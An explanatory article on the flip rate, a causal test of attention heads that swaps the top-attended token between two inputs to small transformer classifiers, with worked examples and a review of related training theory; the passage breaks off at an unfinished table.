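# Swapping the top-attended token between two inputs: the out-of-distribution flip rate as a causal test of attention heads

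## What does an attention head do, and what would it mean to test one causally?

The out-of-distribution flip rate is a measurement on transformer classifiers, neural networks that read a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and assign it a label. An experimenter takes two inputs with different labels, finds the token in each that one component of the network gives the most weight, swaps the two tokens, and counts how often the network switches to the label of the input that the new token came from. Varre, Rofin and Flammarion (2026) introduced the measurement in *Gradient Flow Polarizes Softmax Outputs towards Low-Entropy Solutions* while studying why training tends to concentrate that weight on very few tokens.

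A transformer keeps one vector, a list of numbers, for each position in its input, and attention heads move information between positions. At each position, a head computes a weighted average of information from the whole sequence and adds the result to that position's vector. Most transformers run several heads side by side in each layer and stack many layers. We can't tell from the weights alone whether a head affects a particular answer, because that is a question about cause and effect.

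### One sequence through a small classifier

A simple example is a classifier with one layer, one head and two labels, *animal* and *tool*. Its input is *otter heron newt*, followed by an extra token called CLS (short for "classification"). CLS has no content of its own, but information from the words can collect at its position, and the classifier takes its answer from the vector there. In this invented task, as in the one Varre and colleagues used, every ordinary token belongs to only one label, so any single word is enough to determine the answer.

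The network first turns each token into a vector. The head then multiplies these vectors by learned matrices to get a query from CLS and a key and a value from every token, including CLS. A token's attention score is the dot product of the CLS query and that token's key, which is the sum of the products of their matching entries. If the query is (1, 2) and the key of *otter* is (1, 1), the score is 1 × 1 + 2 × 1 = 3. (Standard transformers also divide by the square root of the number of entries, which this example leaves out.) In the same example, *heron* and *newt* score 1 each, and CLS scores 0.

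A function called softmax turns the scores into attention weights:

weight of token *i* = exp(score of *i*) / sum of exp(score of *j*) over all tokens *j*

The four exponentials are 20.1, 2.7, 2.7 and 1. They add up to 26.5, so *otter* gets a weight of 20.1 / 26.5 = 0.76. The weights are positive and sum to one, so one token can gain weight only if others lose it. The exponential also magnifies differences, so a lead of 2 in score gives *otter* more than seven times the weight of *heron*.

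The head then averages the values using these weights. It multiplies the average by a learned output matrix and adds the result to the CLS vector, which a final layer turns into one score per label. In the simplest case these last steps are linear, so we can apply them to each value before averaging instead of after. The values below already include them, so each value is what its token would add to the two class scores if it had all the weight.

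| Token | Attention score | Attention weight | Value (animal, tool) | Weight × value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| otter | 3 | 0.76 | (2, 0) | (1.52, 0) |
| heron | 1 | 0.10 | (2, 1) | (0.20, 0.10) |
| newt | 1 | 0.10 | (1, 0) | (0.10, 0) |
| CLS | 0 | 0.04 | (0, 1) | (0, 0.04) |
| Sum | | 1.00 | | (1.82, 0.14) |

The class scores are 1.82 for *animal* and 0.14 for *tool*, so the classifier predicts *animal*. The difference between them, 1.68, is the class margin. Its sign decides the prediction, and its size is how much the margin must change before the prediction flips.

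In a real classifier, the starting vector of CLS also contributes the same amount to the class scores for every input, and the model may apply normalisation and a small feedforward network before it scores the labels. None of these parts moves information between positions, so in a one-layer classifier that reads its answer at CLS, a word can affect the answer only through the heads.

### Choosing where to read, and what to carry

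An attention head's query and keys determine which tokens it reads from, and its values and output matrix determine what information it passes on from them. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes these as two separable operations, the query-key circuit (choosing) and the output-value circuit (carrying).

In the example, a large change in the attention weights affects the prediction less than a change that leaves the weights alone. If we change only the key of *otter* so that its score drops from 3 to 0, its weight falls to 0.13, the other words' weights rise, and the margin shrinks from 1.68 to 0.87. If we restore the key and change only the value, from (2, 0) to (0, 2), all the weights stay the same, but the margin falls to −1.36 and the prediction becomes *tool*.

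Elhage and colleagues make the same point with a thought experiment about transformers that have attention layers but no feedforward networks. If we record every attention weight in one run and freeze those weights in a second, the output becomes a linear function of the tokens, because the heads now only carry information. The separation also affects the model's behaviour. In a one-layer language model, a single head that raises the probability of both "keep in mind" and "keep at bay" must also raise the probability of "keep in bay" and "keep at mind", because what it carries from "keep" cannot depend on which preposition attends to it.

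Replacing a whole token is less targeted than either of these edits. The new token has its own key and value, so the swap can change both where the head attends and what information it passes on. In a model with more than one layer, the swap also affects later heads, because they compute their queries, keys and values from vectors that earlier heads have altered.

### Why a large weight is not yet influence

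An attention weight is an observation from an ordinary run of the model, and a token with 76% of the weight does not necessarily supply 76% of the answer. If the value of *otter* were (0.1, 0), it would keep its weight of 0.76 but add only 0.08 to the margin, slightly less than *heron* or *newt* adds with a weight of 0.10. If its value were (2, 2), it would raise both class scores by 1.52 and leave the margin unchanged. A head's output can therefore be large and still point in a direction that the later parts of the model ignore.

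Heads in trained models often give a large weight to a token whose value vector is small. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, ran 992 Wikipedia passages through BERT, an early language model, and compared attention weights with the length of the weighted vectors that the heads add together. The separator token that marks the end of a passage received very large weights but contributed little. For that token, weight and vector length had a rank correlation of −0.69, so larger weights tended to go with shorter vectors. For ordinary words the correlation was close to zero.

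Newer models show the same pattern at attention sinks, which are tokens, often the first in the text, that receive most of a head's attention regardless of the input. Fu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers*, found that the first token's value vector is close to zero in several language models, and that setting it to zero barely reduces performance. In models that process both images and text, *Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen* (2026) reports sinks that receive 29% to 77% of the attention within the image but contribute 3% to 16% of the length of the output vector.

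A token with a small attention weight can also add a large vector to the head's output. As *Attention Approximates Sparse Distributed Memory* (2021) points out, a token with a weight of 0.1 and a value vector of length 20 adds a vector of length 2, which is twice what a token with a value vector of length 1 could add if it received all the weight.

Cunningham and Cirone (2026), in *Contribution Weights*, give some reason to doubt that attention weights rank tokens well, even when sinks are set aside. They split a token's contribution into three factors: its attention weight, the length of its value relative to the output, and how closely the value's direction matches the output's. They then deleted the tokens that various measures ranked highest and recorded how much worse four language models of 7 to 8 billion parameters became at predicting text. In the main tests, which exempted sinks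 from deletion, raw attention weights identified the important tokens less well than any measure that took the values into account.

Attention weights are still useful. In the worked example, the top-weighted token dominates the answer because of its weight and its value together, and because the final layer uses the direction in which that value points. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (Kadem and Zheng, 2026) reviews the long dispute over whether attention explains a model's predictions, a dispute that pushed researchers towards changing something in the model and observing the effect.

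### Interventions and the effects they measure

An intervention is a change that the experimenter imposes, rather than a difference that already exists in the data. Experimenters intervene to answer a counterfactual question about what the output would have been if one thing had been different. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2024) traces the idea to the philosopher David Lewis, who held that an event E causally depends on C if E would have happened with C and would not have happened without it.

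Neural networks are unusually convenient for causal tests because one can run a model again on the same input under any intervention, as Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) observe in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*. A doctor who gives a patient drug A, by contrast, never learns how the same patient would have done on drug B.

Their own example starts from the prompt "The nurse said that". The model gives "he" a probability of 3.1% and "she" 22.4%, a ratio of 0.14. With "man" in place of "nurse" the ratio is 13.1. That difference is the total effect of the word: change the token, let every part of the model respond, and compare the outputs. For a classifier the natural quantity to compare is the class margin. If M(*x*) is the margin on the original input and *x′* is the input with one token changed, then

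total effect = M(*x′*) − M(*x*)

The total effect belongs to the token. It does not tell us which head was responsible, because a token usually has several routes to the answer:

token → head 1, head 2, … → vector at CLS → class scores → prediction

To isolate one route, keep the original input and give a single head the output it would have had on the changed input, with the other routes held fixed:

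effect through head *h* = M(*x*, with the output of *h* taken from *x′*) − M(*x*)

Adding a second head to the small classifier shows the difference. Head 1 still contributes 1.68 to the margin. Head 2 attends mostly to *heron* and contributes 2.00, for a total of 3.68. Replacing *otter* with *chisel* leaves the keys unchanged but changes the value at that position from (2, 0) to (0, 2) in both heads. Head 1's contribution falls from 1.68 to −1.36. Head 2 gives that position a weight of only 0.10, so its contribution falls only from 2.00 to 1.60. The new margin is 0.24. The total effect is −3.44, of which −3.04 passes through head 1 and −0.40 through head 2. Head 1 alone would now predict *tool*, but the total margin is still positive, so the classifier still predicts *animal*.

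In a model with one layer and one head, a word's total effect equals its effect through the head, because there is no other route. The two effects differ once there is a second head.

The sum in the example assumes that the heads' contributions add up. Normalisation, feedforward networks and further layers can break this assumption. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) therefore distinguishes an effect that may spread anywhere downstream from a direct effect, which counts only the part that travels straight from the altered component to the output. In practice the error from assuming additivity may be small. Vig and colleagues were surprised to find that total effects in the language model GPT-2 were close to the sum of the effect through the chosen components and the effect around them. They also found that changing 10 of the 144 heads in the smallest standard version matched the effect of changing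 all of them at once. They altered the heads' attention weights but not their full outputs, so this figure reflects which words the heads attend to and excludes the information a changed word would carry.

Researchers disagree somewhat about how much an intervention proves. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) argue in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* that most counterfactual claims about language models are claims about the average result of an intervention, stated as if they were about a particular case. Their example is a head that affects which name a model uses to complete a sentence. Altering the head's output shows that it contributes on the prompts tested. It does not show that the result will hold on other prompts, or that the head is *the* mechanism, since other paths may exist.

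Part of this worry does not apply to a small classifier. The network is deterministic and the experimenter knows the whole input, so a second run shows what the output would have been with a different word in that input. The warning against inferring "this head produces the answer" from "this change altered the answer" still fully applies.

Experimenters can intervene in three main ways. They can change the input and run the whole model on it. They can remove a component, such as a head, and see what the model does without it (ablation). Or they can run the model on one input while giving a chosen component the value it had on another (activation patching). The flip rate uses the first kind of intervention, exchanging a token in the input, although a head's attention weights determine which token. It therefore directly measures the total effect of a token, even when the result is attributed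 to a head.

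## How is the flip rate computed, and what did the original experiment find?

Varre and colleagues devised the flip rate to check a prediction about training. Their theory, which covers a simplified model of attention, predicts that softmax attention gradually comes to put nearly all its weight on one token, even when other tokens would serve just as well. If a trained classifier behaves this way, its prediction should depend heavily on that token, and replacing it with a token from an input with a different label should often change the prediction. The flip rate measures how often this happens. They used it as evidence that single tokens can have too much influence on a prediction, not to show what any particular head does.

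### A task that any single word can solve

The classifiers sort short sequences into four labels. The vocabulary is split into four disjoint groups of equal size, one for each label. To make an input, the experimenters pick a label, draw random tokens from its group and append CLS. As in the earlier example, one token is enough to identify the label, so a head can solve the task by spreading its weight evenly over the whole sequence, by putting all of it on one token, or by anything in between. The task doesn't favor any of these patterns, so any concentration of weight must come from how the model learns.

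The original experiment used vocabularies of 41, 81 and 161 tokens. Each size is one more than a multiple of four, so the extra token is presumably CLS, which leaves 10, 20 or 40 words per label. The sequence length was 11, presumably ten words and CLS.

Varre and colleagues trained each model for ten passes over 10,000 examples and held back another 1,000 for evaluation. The models had one or two layers, with one, two or four heads per layer, and represented each position as a vector of 128 numbers. The researchers also varied the learning rate, used five random seeds, and tried the models with and without two standard parts: LayerNorm, which rescales each vector, and an MLP, the small feedforward network that usually follows attention.

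None of the models had a positional encoding, which normally gives a transformer each token's position in the sequence, or a causal mask, which would stop each position from attending to later ones. Such a model can't distinguish *otter heron newt* from *newt otter heron*, so its input is in effect an unordered collection of words.

### The attention functions

The experiment included five other ways to turn queries and keys into attention weights, to see whether softmax itself was responsible. In the table, *q* is the query, *k* is the key, *d* is the number of entries in each, and *s* is the usual attention score, *q* · *k* / √*d*. The function elu leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns a negative number *x* into exp(*x*) − 1, so elu plus one is always positive.

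| Name | Weight before normalisation | Divisor, if normalised |
|---|---|---|
| softmax | exp(*s*) | sum over all tokens |
| sigmoid | 1 / (1 + exp(−*s*)) | sum over all tokens |
| elu | elu(*s*) + 1 | sum over all tokens |
| elu · elu | (elu(*q*) + 1) · (elu(*k*) + 1) / √*d* | sum over all tokens |
| mlp | mlp(*q*) · mlp(*k*) / √*d*, where mlp is a small learned network | absolute value of the sum, or 1 if that is larger |
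| linear | *s* | absolute value of the sum, or 1 if that is larger |

Softmax always includes its divisor, but the other five functions appear both with and without one, which makes eleven variants. Without a divisor, the weights don't have to sum to a fixed total, so one token can gain weight while the others keep theirs.

That competition seems to matter more than the exponential in softmax. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024) compares similar functions in language models and measures how often heads treat the first token as an attention sink. The rate was 18% with softmax, 0.4% with sigmoid weights that had no divisor, and 30% with sigmoid weights once the divisor was restored. The three models predicted text about equally well. These results are about sinks, though, which often contribute little to the answer.

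### The swap, step by step

For a given head, the procedure goes as follows.

1. Draw two evaluation sequences with different labels and run the model on both.
2. In each sequence, rank the words by the attention weight they receive from CLS in this head. Leave CLS itself out of the ranking.
3. Exchange the two top-ranked words and keep everything else.
4. Run the whole model again on each altered sequence.
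5. Count a flip whenever the model predicts the donor's label, and average the results for the two altered sequences.

A head's flip rate is the average over many pairs. The top-attended words depend on the head, so each head needs its own swaps and new runs. Varre and colleagues report only each model's highest flip rate across all heads and layers.

Consider a classifier with one layer and one head, and the sequences *otter heron newt vole* (label *animal*) and *chisel rasp awl vice* (label *tool*). Suppose *otter* has an attention score of 3, *chisel* has 2, the other six words have 1 each and CLS has 0. Suppose also that each word's value adds 1 to its own label's score at an attention weight of 1, and that CLS adds nothing. Each class score is then the total attention weight on that label's words.

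The top-attended words are *otter*, with a weight of 0.69, and *chisel*, with 0.45. Exchanging them gives the last two rows of this table:

| Input | Weight on animal words | Weight on tool words | Prediction | Flip? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| otter heron newt vole | 0.97 | 0 | animal | |
| chisel rasp awl vice | 0 | 0.94 | tool | |
| **chisel** heron newt vole | 0.49 | 0.45 | animal | no |
| **otter** rasp awl vice | 0.69 | 0.28 | animal | yes |

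Putting *otter* in the tool sequence flips the predicted label to the animal sequence's label. Putting *chisel* in the animal sequence doesn't cause the corresponding flip, even though *chisel* gets nearly three times as much attention weight as any other word there. One of the two swaps causes a flip, so this pair's flip rate is 50%.

The result is one-sided because, in a one-layer model without positional information, a word has the same attention score in every sequence. Its key depends only on the word, and the query from CLS never changes. A high-scoring word like *otter* therefore tends to receive the most attention in any sequence it is placed in. The average flip rate doesn't show this asymmetry, since a rate of 50% can mean that half the pairs flip in both directions or that every pair flips in only one.

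### What counts as a flip

The accompanying description says to check whether the model changed its prediction, but the code is stricter and counts a flip only if the new prediction is the donor's label. For example, if an animal sequence receives a tool word and the model predicts one of the other two labels, the swap counts as a failure. This is sensible, because a foreign word can change the prediction by confusing the model, without imposing its own label.

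The code also never compares the new prediction with the original one. With four equally common labels, a classifier that gave the same answer to every input would have a flip rate of 25%, because its answer would match the donor's label a quarter of the time. This doesn't matter for an accurate model, which starts from the host's label and can reach the donor's only by changing its answer, but it could matter for a failed training run. Varre and colleagues discarded inaccurate models in another experiment in the study, but they describe no such filter for this one. The task is easy enough that few models should have failed.

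Leaving out CLS also means that the procedure can swap a word that gets little attention. If a head gives 95% of its weight to CLS, the top-attended word has at most 5%, but the procedure still swaps it. The flip rate therefore doesn't measure how concentrated a head's attention is.

### An attack without a search

Varre and colleagues call the setting adversarial and describe it as changing one token with the goal of flipping the prediction. However, the procedure tries only one replacement for each host. An attacker with full access could try every foreign word in every position, which for the smallest vocabulary means 300 altered inputs (10 positions times 30 words). In the worked example, a tool word with a score of 3 would have flipped the animal sequence, but it was not tried because the donor didn't contain it.

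*Understanding In-Context Learning of Linear Models in Transformers Through an Adversarial Lens* (2024) uses gradients, which indicate how the output responds to small changes in the input, to find attacks on transformers that learn regression tasks from examples in their input. The swap involves no such search, so the flip rate gives a lower bound on vulnerability. Each flip in an accurate model proves that a one-word attack exists for that host, but a failed swap doesn't rule out that another word would have worked.

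### Word order and repeated words

The code builds a new sequence that starts with the donor's top word and continues with the host's remaining words in descending order of attention, rather than putting the donor's word where the replaced word stood. This reordering is harmless for these classifiers because they can't detect word order. In a model with positional encodings, it would move almost every word as well as replace one, and either change could cause a flip. Removing the encodings would not always be enough, since a causal mask also gives a model information about position. Adapting the code to an ordinary language model therefore requires putting the donor's token exactly where the old one stood.

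Repeated words are a less obvious complication. Each label has ten words and each sequence is ten words long, so the experimenters presumably drew words with replacement, as otherwise every input with a given label would contain the same ten words. With replacement, many sequences must contain their top-attended word more than once, and the swap removes only one copy.

We can work out how often this happens in a one-layer model, assuming that all the words have different scores. Let *m* be the number of words per label. The top word appears only once if one position holds it and the other nine hold words with lower scores, so

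probability of a single copy = (10 / *m*) × sum of (*j* / *m*)⁹ for *j* = 0 to *m* − 1

This gives 57% for 10 words per label, 77% for 20 and 88% for 40, so the top word has a second copy in about 43%, 23% and 12% of sequences, respectively.

A second copy of the replaced word can keep the prediction from flipping. Suppose the host is *otter otter heron newt* and the donor's word also has a score of 3. The foreign word and the remaining *otter* get equal weight, *heron* and *newt* add a little more for *animal*, and the prediction stays the same. If the host had only one *otter*, the same foreign word would have flipped it. So a swap can fail even when the head attends almost entirely to *otter*. This should lower the flip rate most in the smallest vocabulary, so differences between vocabulary sizes don't necessarily reflect differences in how the models learned to attend.

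### The result

Swapping the top-attended token easily reversed the predictions of softmax models with one layer and one head. The effect gradually weakened with more heads or layers. Varre and colleagues report the rates only in plots, so the direction of the result is clearer than its exact size.

Reporting only each model's highest flip rate makes the decline more convincing, because this choice tends to raise the reported rate in larger models, yet the rates still fell. A model with one layer and one head has a single flip rate, while a model with two layers of four heads has eight, and the largest of eight numbers tends to be higher than a typical one. A low maximum also applies to every head. If the maximum is 10%, no head's top-attended word flips the prediction more often than that. A high maximum is less informative, because the other heads could have any rate below it.

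Varre and colleagues attribute the decline to different heads concentrating on different words. Each head still concentrates on few words, but a swap replaces one head's word and leaves the others' in place. This fits the two-head example in the previous section, where a new word reversed one head's contribution but the other head kept the total on the side of *animal*.

The explanation is plausible, but flip rates alone can't confirm it, since they would also fall if each head spread its weight more evenly. Heads can also duplicate each other. In a separate experiment, the same researchers trained two-layer models to complete a pair of tokens that had appeared earlier in the sequence, and most heads were duplicates when the training penalised only mistakes on the final token. If the classifier's heads had been duplicates, a single swap would have replaced the top-attended word for every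 head, and extra heads would have offered little protection against a flip.

The procedure ranks words by signed weight, which complicates comparisons between attention functions. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* notes that weights can be negative under the linear and mlp functions. A word with a large negative weight comes last in the ranking, so the swap never selects it. But the head subtracts a large multiple of that word's value, so the word may affect the answer more than any other. A low flip rate under these functions is therefore weaker evidence of balanced influence than the same rate under sigmoid, whose weights are always positive.

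Varre and colleagues ran the swaps only on the small classifiers. For language models, they measured how concentrated attention was. They ran two models of 7 billion parameters, one with softmax and one with unnormalised sigmoid attention, on 1,000 text samples and recorded the average share of each head's weight that went to its top token. The softmax model's attention was markedly more concentrated, but this comparison does not show whether those top tokens affected its predictions.

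### What the top token means in a second layer

In the first layer, the vector at a position comes only from the word at that position. By the second layer, the first layer's heads have added information from the rest of the sequence. A second-layer head that gives most of its weight to the position of *otter* therefore receives a mixture, and swapping the input word changes only part of it. The swap also changes the vector at any other position, including CLS, where a first-layer head attended to *otter*.

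Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, argue that this mixing makes raw attention weights unreliable as explanations. *On Identifiability in Transformers* (2019) estimates the extent of mixing in BERT, using gradients to gauge how much each input word contributes to the vector at each position. A word's median contribution to the vector at its own position was 30.6% after the first layer and 10.7% after the last.

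The same analysis also gives some support to the swap in shallow models. Through BERT's first three layers, the word at a position was always the largest single contributor to that position's vector, though the other words together contributed more. If the two-layer classifiers mix information to a similar degree, a swap based on a second-layer head still replaces the largest single contributor to the head's input at that position. However, BERT learned from ordinary text, where neighbouring words matter in different ways. In the classifiers, every word in a sequence points to the same label, so after one layer a position may carry the host's label from the other nine words even when its own word was swapped in.

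## When does exchanging one token change the prediction?

A new token changes the prediction only if it outweighs the tokens that remain from the old input. Whether it does depends on how training has distributed the head's weight and on how the new token's attention score compares with the scores of the tokens around it. Theorems about training answer part of the first question, and a short calculation answers the second for the simplest classifiers.

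### How one token comes to dominate

Varre and colleagues reduce attention to what they call the value-softmax model. It has *p* tokens, each with a score *a* and a value vector, and training adjusts both directly. Softmax turns the scores into weights *s*, and the output is the weighted average of the values. A fixed vector, the target direction, points towards the right answer. The loss is

loss = log(1 + exp(−*M*)), where *M* is the dot product of the output and the target direction

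This is the logistic loss, the two-label case of the usual loss for classifiers. Increasing *M* always lowers it, but it never reaches zero.

Only the part of each value that points along the target direction affects *M*. If *u* is the dot product of a token's value with that direction (its projection), then *M* is the sum of *s* × *u* over all tokens. Gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps, changes each parameter in proportion to how much it reduces the loss. For a target direction of length one, the chain rule gives

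rate of change of *u* for token *i* = γ × *s*ᵢ

rate of change of *a* for token *i* = γ × *s*ᵢ × (*u*ᵢ − *M*)

Here γ = 1 / (1 + exp(*M*)), the probability that the model still gives to the wrong label. Varre and colleagues print both equations (their 6 and 7) with a minus sign in front. The minus sign must be a slip, because it would make the projections shrink and the loss rise, and the derivation in their appendix gives a plus.

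Under these two equations, a token's projection grows faster when the token has more weight. Its score rises when its projection is above the weighted average *M*, and a higher score gives it more weight. For example, if two tokens have projections of 0.2 and 0.1 and equal scores, each has a weight of 0.5, and γ is 0.46. After a step of size 1, both projections have grown by 0.23, but the first token's score has risen by 0.012 and the second's has fallen by the same amount. The weights are now 0.506 and 0.494, so in the next step the first projection grows slightly faster. The gap between the projections widens from 0.100 to 0.105, which then pushes the scores further apart.

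By Theorem 3.2, any number of tokens that start with equal scores and different projections never change rank, and the gap between any two projections only grows, an effect that Varre and colleagues call repulsion. The proof multiplies the gap in projections by a measure of the gap in scores. This product starts at zero and can only increase, so neither gap can close after the start.

Theorem 3.3 shows where the process ends. If δ is the smallest gap between any two projections at the start, then for every token *j* other than the leader

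weight of *j* / weight of the leader ≤ 1 / (1 + (δ / *p*) × *G*)

where *G* is γ added up over the whole of training so far. Under logistic loss γ shrinks roughly as 1 / *t*, where *t* is training time, so *G* grows like log *t* and has no upper limit. Every ratio therefore goes to zero, and the weights approach a one-hot vector, with 1 for one token and 0 for the rest. The winner is the token whose value happened to point most towards the right answer at the start.

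The other tokens' weights shrink slowly. A sharper estimate in the same study has them falling as 1 / (log *t*)², so going from *t* = 1,000 to *t* = 1,000,000 cuts them only by a factor of about four. The winning token's projection grows without limit, while the others' projections stay bounded. That token ends up with nearly all the weight and by far the largest value.

### Why squared loss stops short

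Squared loss measures the squared distance between the output and a target vector. The equations keep the same form, but γ is now the remaining error, which shrinks exponentially as the output approaches the target. *G* therefore has a finite limit. The leader still pulls ahead, but the others keep some of their weight.

By this reasoning, anything that slows learning should make the weights more concentrated, since the error persists for longer. Varre and colleagues found that in regression problems where some directions are harder to learn than others, greater unevenness in difficulty led to slower training and more concentrated weights.

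They also tried replacing the exponential in softmax while keeping the divisor. Squaring the scores can still make the weights one-hot, but using the plain scores is usually too weak to do so. Sigmoid weights without a divisor showed no comparable concentration. These results agree with the evidence from attention sinks that competition between tokens matters more than the exponential.

### From the theorem to a classifier

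The value-softmax model is simpler than even the smallest classifier in the swap experiment. Its scores and values are separate parameters, while in a transformer a word's key and value come from the same embedding, the vector that represents the word. The word also has the same embedding in every sequence, so *otter* might compete with *heron* in one and with *vole* in another. Varre and colleagues partly address these differences with a tied version, in which one matrix supplies both the scores and the values. In simulations, it also settled on a single token.

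They name the single target direction as a key limitation, and a classifier with four labels needs more than one direction. A feedforward network after the head can also change the relation between attention weight and class score. Because each classifier trained in batches of 256 examples, it had only about 400 updates, which is few for a process that advances with the logarithm of time. The theorem is a good reason to expect concentration in these classifiers, but it doesn't determine how much they will have reached when training stops.

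Other proofs come closer to a real classifier in some respects. *Max-Margin Token Selection in Attention Mechanism* (2023) shows that gradient descent on the query turns it towards a direction that separates locally optimal tokens from the rest by the widest margin. *Attention with Trained Embeddings Provably Selects Important Tokens* (Wu, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2025) adds embeddings that all sequences share, in a model with one softmax head, a trainable CLS vector, two labels and a fixed output vector.

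The proof has two stages. In the first, a single gradient step moves each word's embedding along the output vector, in proportion to how much more often the word occurs with one label than with the other. In the second, the embeddings stay fixed and only the CLS vector trains. Its length grows without limit, so any gap between words' attention scores grows too. If its direction settles, the word that reveals the label gets the highest score in each sequence. Some irrelevant words may tie with it, but Wu and colleagues give a further condition that rules out such ties.

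The swap task is nearly the opposite of the one Wu and colleagues study, though the conclusion sounds the same. They assume that each sequence contains exactly one word that reveals the label and that the others carry no information. Concentrating attention on that word is then the right solution, because weight on any other word is wasted. In the swap task every word reveals the label, so spreading the weight would work just as well. The words also differ little in frequency. With 10 words per label, each should occur about 2,500 times in the training set, give or take 2%. Which word gets the highest score probably depends on small random differences, mostly in the starting weights, much as the winner in the value-softmax model depends on the initial projections.

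Neither proof covers models with several heads. Sagitova, Duranthon and Zdeborová (2026), in *Specialization of softmax attention heads*, analyse a model in which the heads must find one relevant token among noise. All the heads first learn the same average signal. They later diverge one after another, though some remain redundant. In a simulation with two heads and 10,000 dimensions, the shared phase began at about time 1 and the divergence at about time 10. If classifiers behave similarly, heads that have trained only briefly may still favour the same token. This is a guess, because the paper uses squared loss and a task with only one relevant token.

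### The score that the new word must reach

Consider a trained classifier with one layer, one head and no positional information. Assume that each word's value supports only that word's own label, that all values are equally large, and that nothing else in the model favours one label over another. The host's words have attention scores *a*₁, *a*₂, …, *a*ₙ in descending order. The swap replaces the highest-scoring word with a donor word with score *b*.

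After the swap, the donor's word has a weight proportional to exp(*b*), and the host's remaining words have weights proportional to exp(*a*₂), …, exp(*a*ₙ). All of them share the same softmax divisor, so it cancels, along with whatever weight CLS receives. The prediction flips if

exp(*b*) > exp(*a*₂) + … + exp(*a*ₙ)

or, taking logarithms,

*b* > log(exp(*a*₂) + … + exp(*a*ₙ))

The prediction flips only if the donor's word gets more than half of the weight that goes to words. This condition is the same for two labels and four, because neither the donor's word nor the remaining words support the other labels. In the earlier example of *chisel* and *otter*, the three remaining words each had a score of 1, which puts the threshold at 2.10. *Otter*'s score of 3 was above it, and *chisel*'s score of 2 was just below.

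The threshold does not contain *a*₁, the score of the word that left. However, an experimenter usually sees weights, and the same condition can be written with the weight *w* that the removed word had, as a share of the weight on all words:

*b* > *a*₁ − log(*w* / (1 − *w*))

So the more weight the old word had, the further the new word's score can fall short of the old one's.

| Removed word's share of the weight | Score the donor's word needs, compared with the removed word's |
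|---|---|
| 0.10 | more than 2.20 above it |
| 0.50 | above it |
| 0.80 | no more than 1.39 below it |
| 0.90 | no more than 2.20 below it |
| 0.99 | no more than 4.60 below it |

The first row covers a head that attends uniformly to ten words. If the donor's word has the same score as the others, it gets a weight of 0.1 against their combined 0.9, so the prediction doesn't flip unless its value is more than nine times as large as theirs. When values differ in size, each exponential in the condition is multiplied by the size of that word's value, so doubling a word's value lowers the score it needs by 0.69. This probably matters in practice, because the leading token in the value-softmax model also acquires the largest value. If that carries over to the classifiers, their top words should flip predictions more easily than the equal-value condition suggests.

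Longer inputs raise the threshold. If all the other words have the same score, the donor's word must exceed that score by 2.20 when there are nine others, by 4.60 when there are 99 and by 6.91 when there are 999. *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)* (2024) proves that scores stay within fixed bounds when the vocabulary is finite, and that attention weights must therefore spread out as the input grows. For a given one-head classifier of this kind, no single word could flip the prediction beyond some input length. A lemma in *Sessa* (2026) shows that a word whose score exceeds every other by log((*n* − 1) / ε) has a weight of at least 1 − ε, so in a ten-word input a lead of 4.50 guarantees a weight of at least 90%.

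A concentrated head can still be insensitive to small changes in its attention scores. *Exact Attention Sensitivity and the Geometry of Transformer Stability* (2026) measures how far such changes can shift the attention weights, and finds that one-hot attention is the least sensitive case. If one token's score is 10 higher than any other's, adding 0.1 to another token's score barely changes the weights. A swap is a larger change because it removes the top-scoring token.

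The new word must itself attract attention. *Towards Understanding the Word Sensitivity of Attention Layers* (Bombari and Mondelli, 2024) shows that in a softmax attention layer with random weights, some change to a single token's vector shifts the output by a constant fraction however long the text is, provided that the vectors have enough dimensions. This is because the altered token can draw most of the attention to itself. In a random fully connected layer, the largest possible shift shrinks as one over the square root of the length. But the attention result concerns the most effective change to the vector, whereas a word swapped in from a donor input gets whatever score the trained model assigns it.

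### Strong attention without a flip

Suppose the host has ten words, one with a score of 5, one with a score of 4 and eight with a score of 0. Ignoring CLS, the top word has a weight of 148.4 / 211.0 = 0.70, which most people would call strong attention. Suppose the donor has one word with a score of 4 and nine with a score of 0. Its top word has an even larger weight, 0.86.

When the donor's word replaces the host's top word, the host has two words with a score of 4, one from each label, and eight with zero:

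weight of the donor's word = 54.6 / (54.6 + 54.6 + 8) = 0.47

The host's runner-up also gets 0.47, and the eight low-scoring words contribute the remaining 0.07 to the host's label, so the prediction stays the same. The threshold was 4.14, so a score slightly above 4 would have changed it.

The swap failed even though the head had attended strongly to the removed word in the host and even more strongly to its replacement in the donor. The replacement's weight of 0.86 was relative to weak competitors in the donor, so it is a poor guide to the weight the word will get in another sequence. The swap in the opposite direction succeeds easily because the host's old top word has a score of 5 and every other word in the donor scores zero, which gives it 94% of the weight. One of the two swaps changes the prediction, so the pair's flip rate is 50%.

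Under the equal-value assumptions, if each top word has more than half of the weight in its own sequence, at least one of the two swaps flips the prediction. The word with the higher score (or either word, if they tie) always flips the other sequence's prediction, because it replaces a word that already outweighed everything else there and its own score is at least as high. A one-head classifier that always gives one word a majority of the weight therefore has a flip rate of at least 50%.

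### How often winner-take-all attention flips

A head that always gives practically all its weight to the highest-scoring word can have a flip rate below 100%. After the swap, the host still contains its original second-highest-scoring word, and the donor's word must score higher than that word to flip the prediction.

Suppose that each sequence has ten different words and that the scores of all twenty are in random order. Random order is a reasonable starting point because words with different labels never occur together in training, so softmax never makes them compete directly. The donor's word fails only if the host's top two words both outscore it, which means that the two highest scores out of twenty are both in the host:

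probability of failure = (10 / 20) × (9 / 19) = 9 / 38

The flip rate is then 29/38, or about 76%. In 53% of pairs, the two highest scores fall in different sequences and both swaps flip the prediction, while in the other 47% only one does.

If the experimenters drew words with replacement, repeated words lower this further. Where a second copy of the host's top word remains after the swap, the donor's word must beat that copy, and its chance of doing so is only about one half. The calculation also has to allow for sequences with fewer than ten different words. Still assuming random order and winner-take-all attention, the expected flip rates are:

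| Words per label | Sequences with a second copy of the top word | Expected flip rate |
|---|---|---|
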